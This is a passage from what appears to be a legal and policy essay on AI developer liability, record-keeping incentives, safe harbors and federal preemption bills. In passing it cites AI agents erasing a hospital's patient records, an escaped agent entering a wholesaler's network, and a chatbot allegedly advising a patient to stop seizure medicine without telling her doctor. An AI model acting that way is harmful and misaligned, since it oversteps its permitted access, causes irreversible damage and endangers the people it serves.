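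Hugging Face or the Australian government would need to negotiate with OpenAI or bring a claim to recover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. They would be stronger claimants than the wholesaler, because they can pay their own lawyers and OpenAI has admitted that its agents were responsible. Those advantages also make a private settlement easier. Its terms could stay secret, so the lack of a lawsuit would not show that OpenAI had paid nothing.

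## Does the threat of lawsuits make developers investigate and record less?

Plaintiffs and regulators depend heavily on the records a developer makes, so a developer that fears lawsuits may prefer to make fewer. In a negligence case, a test report that describes a danger is strong evidence that the developer should have guarded against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that AI companies may therefore avoid investigating or documenting their models' risks. That would reduce their legal exposure without making anyone safer.

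Under American law, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant documents, and a judge can punish it for destroying them. But the law imposes no general duty to create such documents or to run tests whose results might be embarrassing.

A developer that doesn't investigate its risks can still lose a lawsuit, because negligence covers dangers it should have known about. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a 1932 case in which a court found it careless to run a tugboat without a working radio receiver, although doing so was common practice. A plaintiff could likewise argue that developers should run a certain test even if none of them does. But that argument is harder to make to a jury than one based on the developer's own written warning.

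### Whether to run the test

Suppose releasing a new agent untested would cause $20 million of expected harm. For $3 million, the developer can test the agent and fix its worst weaknesses, which cuts the expected harm to $12 million. This is worth doing because it prevents $8 million of expected harm. But the test also produces a list of the weaknesses that remain.

Assume victims can always show that the agent caused their losses, and that they win half of their negligence claims if the developer never ran the test. Without the test, the developer expects to pay $10 million in damages. If it runs the test, the list raises the victims' chance of winning to 80%, so the developer expects to pay $9.6 million in damages on top of the $3 million. Skipping the test saves it $2.6 million.

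The developer decides against testing only because of the written record. If the list had no effect on the victims' chances in court, testing would cost the developer only $9 million in total, and it would run the test. A perfectly informed court might not blame the developer for leaving weaknesses that cost too much to fix, but a jury may see the list as proof that the developer knew and did nothing.

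Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, count this work as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Another possibility is to presume that a developer was at fault if it has no record of a test. The table compares these rules.

| Rule | Cost if it skips the test | Cost if it runs the test | What it does |
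|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence; the list helps victims | $10 million | $12.6 million | Skips it |
| Negligence; testing counts as care, which cancels the effect of the list | $10 million | $9 million | Runs it |
| Strict liability | $20 million | $15 million | Runs it |
| Duty to test, with a $1 million penalty and no effect on lawsuits | $11 million | $12.6 million | Skips it |
| Duty to test, with the same penalty; victims win 80% of claims if the developer skipped it | $17 million | $12.6 million | Runs it |
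| Presumed fault without a record; victims then win 90% of claims | $18 million | $12.6 million | Runs it |

Strict liability removes the developer's reason to avoid investigating risks, because what it knows no longer affects whether it pays damages. But victims must still prove causation, so the developer would have a reason to keep fewer logs of what its agents do.

A legal duty to test won't get developers to test if the penalty for skipping it is small, unless courts also treat a skipped test as evidence of carelessness. Even then, a developer could choose a weak test that finds nothing, unless the law specifies the test or someone outside the company checks it.

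If the law presumed a developer was at fault when records are missing, a regulator wouldn't need to catch the developer, but the law would have to specify which records this covers. The EU's presumption against companies that fail to disclose evidence probably doesn't apply to tests that were never run, because a company can't disclose results that don't exist.

### Lawyers and cyberattacks

Lawyers already limit what companies write down after cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) documents this practice through more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. When hackers break into a company, its insurer often sends it to a law firm, which hires the technical investigators.

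This arrangement helps the company argue that it doesn't have to hand over the investigators' findings in discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on a data breach. In response, many lawyers stopped asking for such reports. One lawyer said that investigators wrote reports in about 75% of cases before the ruling and in at most 25% afterward.

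Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 23 lawyers. None always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". When lawyers did allow a report, they often edited it, and one told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs".

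Recommendations worried the lawyers most. If an investigator lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, a plaintiff in the next lawsuit can cite the six it didn't make. The list of remaining weaknesses in the agent example creates the same problem.

Investigators said that without a written report, a company's security staff find it harder to ask for money or to check whether they have fixed the problem. Lawyers were also more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures tend to be the least documented.

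*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion study with three of the same researchers, found that one of the largest US cyber insurers sees a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. Hiring investigators through a lawyer is still standard advice (Mondaq, *Cyber Incident Response*, 2026).

These interviews are good evidence of what lawyers do, but they don't measure whether companies without reports suffer more attacks afterward. Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice worked just as well. Their fear of lawsuits may be exaggerated, because few cyber incidents lead to a suit and fewer still reach discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that law firms specialising in breaches emphasise the danger partly to protect their own business. If so, even a small risk of liability can lead companies to keep far fewer records.

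By contrast, almost everyone interviewed thought that fear of lawsuits had little effect on security work done before an attack. Companies hire outsiders to assess their security or try to break in, and opponents in a lawsuit can usually obtain the results. Interviewees thought that finding a weakness early was worth this legal risk. Some lawyers did tone down alarming reports, and one told the security firm to leave a damning report in draft.

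A developer's pre-release tests resemble this earlier work. The evidence therefore suggests that fear of lawsuits would mostly change how developers word their test results, and would do more harm to their accident investigations. But a hacked company bears much of the loss itself, so it has a strong reason to look for weaknesses. A developer has less reason to look for a fault that would mainly harm strangers, such as the furniture wholesaler in the earlier example. The finding that lawsuits mostly affect how test results are worded is therefore less reliable for AI.

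### Whether AI companies do the same

Trout and colleagues argue, based on evidence from cyber insurance, that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and they see no reason to think AI will be an exception. None of the three studies offers direct evidence that an AI developer has avoided a test or left an incident unrecorded for fear of a lawsuit.

OpenAI's recent conduct is mixed evidence on whether the threat of lawsuits discourages investigation. It was already facing many lawsuits when it began searching its training records for incidents, and it told Australia about an intrusion that might otherwise have stayed secret. Both actions suggest that it was not trying to avoid learning about incidents. But it began the search after the Hugging Face attack had become public, when refusing to look would have been hard to defend.

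The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting give other developers a reason to be wary of monitoring users' conversations. If OpenAI had never monitored the attacker's conversations, the plaintiffs would have had less evidence that it could foresee the attack. If courts penalise companies for ignoring warnings but not for failing to look for them, monitoring will become a legal risk.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and to insist on logs and records of near misses. This could work, since a developer that needs insurance can't easily refuse. But cyber insurers could also have demanded written reports, and most accepted spoken summaries because they thought secrecy was in their own interest.

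### A published rule becomes evidence

A company's published documents can also help people sue it. In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. According to IBTimes UK, they allege that ChatGPT gave her a day-by-day plan to stop taking her seizure medicine over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died in February, about two days after her last dose.

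The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave. The Model Spec has a firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text, which users can't override, but its guidance against giving regulated medical advice has less authority. Wan's parents argue that OpenAI knew how to write a firm rule and should have written one for prescription drugs.

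This argument could help plaintiffs prove a design defect by showing that a safer design was possible. They would normally need expert witnesses or documents from discovery to show that, but the Model Spec was available before they filed suit.

OpenAI has not yet answered the complaint in court. It has called the death heartbreaking and said it has since discontinued the model Wan used. It could argue that even a firm written rule does not guarantee how a model will behave, and that copyrighted text is easier to recognise than a conversation that amounts to prescribing. A strict ban might also block useful answers. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

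These are reasonable replies, but a plan to take a patient off a seizure drug is very different from general health information. The parents must also prove causation. The medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and according to the complaint, the level of the drug in her body was a fifth of the minimum effective amount.

A lawyer at another AI company might conclude from this suit that the company should make its public rules vaguer. If OpenAI had published only a promise to handle medical questions responsibly, the parents could not have pointed to a contrast with copyright. The state documentation laws would allow this change, because they don't require detailed public rules for everyday behavior.

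Vague public rules would give a company only limited protection from lawsuits. Engineers need precise rules to train and test a model, so the company would probably keep a detailed internal version, which a plaintiff could obtain in discovery. Vagueness would mainly protect the company against people who need the public version to start a case. Customers and researchers would also lose useful information.

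It is too early to tell whether the Wan suit will make developers investigate and record less. The fall in transparency scores came before the suit, so it isn't evidence of such an effect. A better test would be to compare companies' published rules before and after plaintiffs began citing them.

### Requiring records while keeping liability

*Catastrophic Liability* argues for developing documentation and liability together. It says voluntary standards already have legal force, because courts can use them to decide what reasonable care requires. For example, guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that companies plan how to halt a system whose risks are unacceptable. A developer without such a plan might be negligent, especially if it has publicly acknowledged those risks and promised to follow recognised standards. Good records would also help a careful developer defend itself.

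The argument is right about careful developers, but it overstates how certain the benefit of documentation is. Before running a test, a developer doesn't know whether the results will help or hurt its defense. If public promises raise the standard a court will apply, a company also has a reason to promise less. The paper answers objections about slower progress, unenforceable standards and technical opacity, but not the objection that liability makes companies fear their own records will be used against them.

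This objection is much weaker if the law requires developers to keep the records. In the earlier example, the developer ran the required test when skipping it made losing a lawsuit more likely, but a $1 million penalty was not enough to make it do so. This supports the paper's claim that legal duties and liability work best together.

But a company can keep the required records without examining its risks honestly. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, even though companies formally complied with the rules. The paper recommends independent audits and safety boards with the power to halt development. It also recommends capping the liability of certified developers, which is a form of safe harbor.

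### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation shows how a government can encourage candor without abolishing liability. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

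The system protects individuals from their regulator, but after a crash, victims can still sue the airline, obtain maintenance records and question witnesses. A separate federal law keeps the official investigators' conclusions about the crash's cause out of damages suits, although courts can admit their factual findings.

Trout and colleagues propose a similar voluntary, anonymous database for AI incidents at NIST. Reports would be harder to keep anonymous than in aviation, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Readers could easily guess which company had reported an unusual attack by its agents. AI engineers also have no licence to lose, so protection from a regulator would give them less reason to report than it gives pilots.

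Schwarcz and colleagues address lawsuits more directly in their proposal for cyberattacks, which would protect a company's incident investigation from use in court, whether or not a lawyer directed it. In return, the company would have to publish specific, standardised facts about the attack, which plaintiffs and regulators could use. They reject earlier proposals to also protect security work done before an attack, because that would hide evidence of carelessness and there is little sign that lawsuits discourage such work.

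If the same rule applied to AI, the developer in the hospital example could write a frank review of why its agent erased the patient records and list every improvement it might make. The hospital couldn't use that review in court, but the developer would have to disclose the facts, including the agent's logs and which tests it had run. The hospital could still obtain the email in which a manager decided to skip the deletion test, because the manager wrote it before the accident. American evidence law already has a similar rule for repairs, which generally prevents a plaintiff from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the defendant had been careless.

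Deciding when an incident begins would be difficult. A hacked company can usually tell its routine security checks from its response to a break-in, but AI developers often discover dangerous behavior during tests. If every surprising test result counted as an incident, a developer could hide much of its safety testing from plaintiffs. Protection would be easier to justify if it began only after a model had affected someone outside the company.

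## Should following documentation rules protect a company from lawsuits?

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting only a company's review of an accident, so victims could still sue. Some legislators would go further and limit lawsuits against developers that publish certain documents or pass an outside check.

### What breach and compliance prove now

In many states, a company that breaks a safety statute without a good excuse is negligent as a matter of law. Some of the chatbot plaintiffs rely on this rule, called negligence per se. In other states, the breach is only evidence of negligence, and the jury decides how much it matters. Either way, the plaintiff must show that the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people like the plaintiff.

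The AI documentation laws meet this condition only for very large harms. Illinois's act concerns catastrophic risk. If a developer skipped a biological-weapons test that its framework had promised, and an attack followed, the victims could argue negligence per se. The patient in the hospital example probably couldn't, because the legislature wasn't trying to prevent individual drug reactions. She could still offer a broken promise as ordinary evidence of carelessness. In either case, the developer might argue that the legislature gave individuals no right to sue over the act, so courts shouldn't let them enforce it indirectly.

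A clerical breach is even weaker evidence that a company carelessly caused harm. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman sued a chiropractor who she said had paralysed her, and pointed out that he had no licence to practise medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove careless treatment. Likewise, a developer that publishes its framework a month late has broken the law, but the delay will rarely have injured anyone.

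A company that obeys a safety statute can cite its compliance as evidence of care, but a jury may still find it careless, because such statutes usually set only a minimum. The Ford Pinto met the federal safety standards in force when it was built, yet a California jury made Ford pay a passenger who was burned when the fuel tank caught fire. Obeying a documentation rule should be weaker evidence of care than obeying a safety statute, because it requires no particular precaution.

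### How a legislature can give compliance more weight

The mildest change is a presumption of care. Texas courts presume that a manufacturer isn't liable for a product's design if the product met the mandatory federal standard for the risk in question. The victim can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate, or that the manufacturer withheld important information from the government.

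An affirmative defense defeats the claim, but the company has to raise and prove it. Since 2018, Ohio has offered one to businesses sued over data breaches if their security programs reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as one from NIST. The victim can use discovery to find out whether the company followed the framework.

Immunity also defeats the claim, often before the victim has seen any internal documents. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, can have the same result because it leaves the victim with no state-law claim to bring.

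### The balloon catheter

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) is the leading example of preemption in product safety. In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery when a doctor inflated it. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued over the catheter's design and labelling. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal law preempted their claims.

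The FDA had given Medtronic the approval it needed to sell the catheter, and a 1976 statute bars states from imposing safety "requirements" on medical devices that differ from the federal ones. The Court held that tort duties are such requirements, because a jury that calls a design careless is in effect telling the manufacturer to build the device differently. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the statute to protect patients and had not shown any intent to take away their right to sue.

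The ruling depended on how thorough the federal review was. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application of this kind, weighed the device's benefits against its risks, and could refuse approval. After approval, the manufacturer needed permission for any change that affected safety. Most devices go through a quicker process, in which the FDA mainly checks whether they are equivalent to one already on sale. That process took about 20 hours on average, and in 1996 the Court had let a patient sue over a device that went through it. Even after the longer review, a patient can sue under state law if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

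No official in California, New York or Illinois has to spend even 20 hours on a safety framework before a developer releases a model.

### Immunity with nothing in return

Congress passed Section 230 to address a problem much like the one in the previous section, where developers are safer if they don't investigate. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. A service that never looked at its users' posts would have been safer. Section 230 removed this penalty for screening in 1996, but it did not require services to screen posts.

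Courts soon held that the immunity applies even after a victim complains. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr because his former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send more than 1,000 strangers to his home and workplace. Herrick said Grindr had ignored about 100 complaints. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case in 2019, mainly because of Section 230.

Section 230 probably did let small websites host millions of users' posts without fear of ruinous lawsuits, as its supporters say. But because the immunity had no conditions, it also protected companies that could have cheaply stopped a harm they knew about. A safe harbor for AI developers should at least end when a developer ignores a specific warning, such as the one the plaintiff in Doe v. OpenAI says she sent.

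### What a safe harbor can buy

A safe harbor can lead developers to take precautions that they would not take under liability alone. In the earlier containment example, a strictly liable developer skipped a $10 million precaution because only 40% of accidents led to payment. If the legislature offers immunity to any developer that installs the containment, the developer will install it, because the $10 million cost is less than the $12 million in damages it would otherwise expect to pay. Expected harm then falls from $30 million a year to $10 million.

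The best argument for a safe harbor is that protection from lawsuits might persuade a company to spend $10 million on a precaution, while state penalties of at most $3 million can't. A safe harbor can also be voluntary, which makes it easier to pass.

The result depends on what the legislature requires in exchange for immunity. If it offered the same immunity for publishing a safety plan that cost $100,000 to write, the developer would publish the plan and skip the containment. Expected harm would stay at $30 million, and the victims would receive no compensation.

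Even a well-chosen condition gives a developer no reason to do more than it requires. Suppose engineers then invent a further safeguard that costs $2 million a year and prevents $6 million of the remaining $10 million of harm. The table is based on the assumption that a developer with the safeguard would owe nothing and one without it would risk paying for all the remaining accidents.

| Effect of meeting the old standard | Share of accidents that lead to payment | Expected damages without the new safeguard | What the developer does |
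|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | 40% | $4 million | Adds it |
| Presumption of care | 25% | $2.5 million | Adds it |
| Affirmative defense or immunity | 0% | $0 | Skips it |

The presumption preserves the developer's incentive to add the safeguard as long as victims can still win often enough. In this example, which uses invented percentages, the developer adds it if more than 20% of accidents lead to payment.

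A legislature could add the new safeguard to the standard, but that might take years, whereas a jury could consider the safeguard in the next case. The delay matters more for AI than for catheters because the best tests and safeguards change quickly. A standard written in 2026 could excuse a developer in 2030 for ignoring precautions that all its rivals take.

Supporters of protection also say that uncertainty about the cost of lawsuits deters investment. Nobody has measured how much investment this prevents, and AI companies have raised enormous sums without immunity. A presumption that companies meeting a clear standard took reasonable care would remove some of the uncertainty and still let the worst cases reach a jury.

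### Immunity for publishing documents

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025, offers AI developers immunity in return for disclosure. The immunity covers errors by AI systems that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. The developer must publish a summary of the model's training, performance and limits, publish the instructions that govern its behavior, and tell professionals how the model is known to fail. It must update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure, and it loses the immunity if it misses that deadline and harm results. The immunity doesn't cover recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing.

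The act's trade of documentation for legal protection is more careful than it first appears. A radiologist who knows that a model often misses small tumours can check for them, and remains liable for malpractice if she doesn't. Drug makers can already, in most cases, satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. The act would not help OpenAI in the chatbot suits, because people used the model directly, not through a professional.

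The RISE Act would protect a developer that honestly describes a fault but doesn't fix it. If the model misses a tumour, and a careful radiologist who reasonably relied on the model misses it too, the patient would have no claim against either of them. Describing known faults could be much cheaper for a company than correcting them.

An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and transparency reports, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill.

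Under SB 3444, a developer could have owed damages for a careless accident that killed one person but not for one that killed 100. The bill would have removed liability for the larger accident without requiring any particular precaution. A defender could argue that liability deters such disasters poorly anyway, because no company could pay for them in full, but that is a reason to add a safety standard.

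### Protection for passing an outside check

An early draft of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have had private certifiers, authorized by the state, certify AI models. A developer sued for personal injury or property damage would have had an affirmative defense if its model was certified at the time of the injury. Legislators rewrote the bill before Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026, so the defense applies only if the final text includes it.

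The policy analyst Dean Ball sets out a similar idea in more depth in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposes that government authorise several competing private bodies to check whether developers meet "a heightened standard of care". Joining would be voluntary. Developers that joined would be protected from tort claims over misuse by their users, but not from other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

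Ball would protect companies only from lawsuits over misuse. The patient whose records an agent erased and the furniture wholesaler whose network an escaped agent entered could still sue, because those agents malfunctioned. But unless the scheme made an exception, the families of people killed by a gunman who had planned the attack with a chatbot could not sue, even if the developer had ignored warnings about him.

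Ball argues that one government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competition among private bodies would show which methods of oversight work. But these bodies would also compete on cost, and developers would choose among them, which could make them as lenient as the credit rating agencies were before 2008. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, but its success would depend on whether the government was willing to withdraw a lenient body's authority.

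Ball has also drafted a bill that requires transparency without granting immunity. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require companies that spend at least $1 billion on frontier research over three years to publish a safety framework. Developers with 25 million monthly American users would have to publish the rules that govern their models' behavior if minors might foreseeably use those models. The FTC would enforce both duties.

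The draft would bar states for three years from imposing new duties on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Tort claims would continue, and published documents would inform those lawsuits rather than replace them. Courts would consider how the developer had distributed the model and who controlled it when the harm occurred, but this would not create a defense or change the burden of proof. Ball reasons that tort law suits a fast-changing technology better than fixed rules or licences do.

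### What the federal bills would displace

The main federal bills on frontier AI would override state documentation laws, which raises the question of whether they would also override tort claims.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. A state could try to save an existing law by arguing that its obligations aren't "new". Whistleblower protection isn't among the three areas, so those parts of the California and Illinois acts would probably survive.

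Tort claims would probably survive as well, because the bill exempts generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. But it doesn't mention tort law by name, and the ban covers any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement". After *Riegel*, a developer could argue that "requirement" includes tort duties. If victims of a cyberattack claimed that the developer should have warned the public what its model could do, the developer would call this a state rule about disclosing catastrophic risk. The victims would answer that negligence law applies to everyone. They have the better argument, but Congress could spare them years of litigation by adding the words "including tort law".

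A state law modelled on the ARCH Act targets AI developers, so the exception for general laws would not cover it. It might not need the exception, because strict liability for catastrophes is not a duty to disclose, undergo an audit or report an incident.

The FRONTIER Act gives developers no immunity, but it largely shields the licensed organisations that would assess the largest developers. Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An assessor that followed the rules could not lose such a suit. This protection addresses the risk that assessors would refuse to work, as the rating agencies did in 2010. But it would also leave the threat of losing a licence as almost the only deterrent to carelessness.

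Two other drafts are harder to judge. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for developers and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The bill would strengthen victims' claims if they could cite the duty of care in court, but it would end those claims if the duty replaced state law and only the secretary could enforce it.

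Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft bill. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* says the bill would override state and local rules in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act. It would also require outside evaluations and let a federal judge suspend a dangerous model at the Commerce Department's request. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) mentions no immunity from tort claims, but the draft is private, and whether it gives companies any such protection could depend on its exact wording.

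| Bill | State laws it would displace | Would tort claims survive? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Probably |
| Senate draft | State AI laws, not yet specified | Unclear; no text published by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | The same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act, including local rules | No reported limit on them |
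| Ball's transparency bill | New duties on developers in four areas, for three years | Yes |

### One national rule or a minimum

Technology companies want a single national standard because they find it costly to follow different state laws. The trade association CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on CCIA's assumptions. The figure also covers every kind of state AI law. Replacing only the three frontier laws would save much less, because they apply mainly to a few rich companies and closely resemble one another.

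State legislators reply that Congress may set a weak rule and then leave it alone. An earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The July text has no time limit.

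On 19 November Trahan announced a compromise in which the federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stronger rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the problem that someone would have to decide which rules are stronger. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is clearly stricter than California's 15 days. It is harder to compare a state audit of whether a developer kept its promises with a federal assessment of whether the developer's precautions are adequate.

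None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because Trump will still be president.

### When immunity would be a fair exchange

The medical-device law suggests that victims should get a review by an expert with no stake in the product in exchange for their right to sue. The expert should examine the model itself, not only the developer's description of its methods, and should be able to stop its release. The developer should be protected only from lawsuits over risks that the review covered, so passing a test for biological weapons shouldn't protect it when its agent deletes a hospital's files. It should also lose the protection if it misled the reviewer or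 changed the model in a way that made the review out of date.

The state framework laws fail nearly all of these tests because a developer can release a model whether or not anyone finds its plan adequate.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer. A federal official would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed assessor to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But a developer would not need the assessor's approval before releasing a model. It would have to respond to the assessor's recommendations, but the bill does not expressly require it to accept them.

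The bill's test of adequacy is also too lenient to support immunity. Under the test, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer in the earlier example could spend $300 million a year to halve its risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If its models brought benefits worth $50 billion a year, those benefits would outweigh the $1 billion of expected harm, and the developer would pass without taking the precaution. Under the Hand formula it would be negligent, because the $300 million precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm. Immunity for every developer that passed would therefore excuse carelessness that tort law exists to discourage.

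A duty to publish can justify a narrower protection. If a developer has clearly and accurately warned a hospital that its agent sometimes deletes backups, the hospital should not be able to claim that nobody warned it. The hospital could have kept a separate copy. A patient harmed by the lost data never saw the warning and could not have acted on it, so it should not affect her claim.

When the people harmed are strangers or patients, a presumption of reasonable care is a better reward for following documentation rules than immunity, and only developers that have passed an independent review of the relevant risk should receive it. If a legislature grants immunity, it should also provide another source of payment for the injured, as Congress did for children injured by vaccines.
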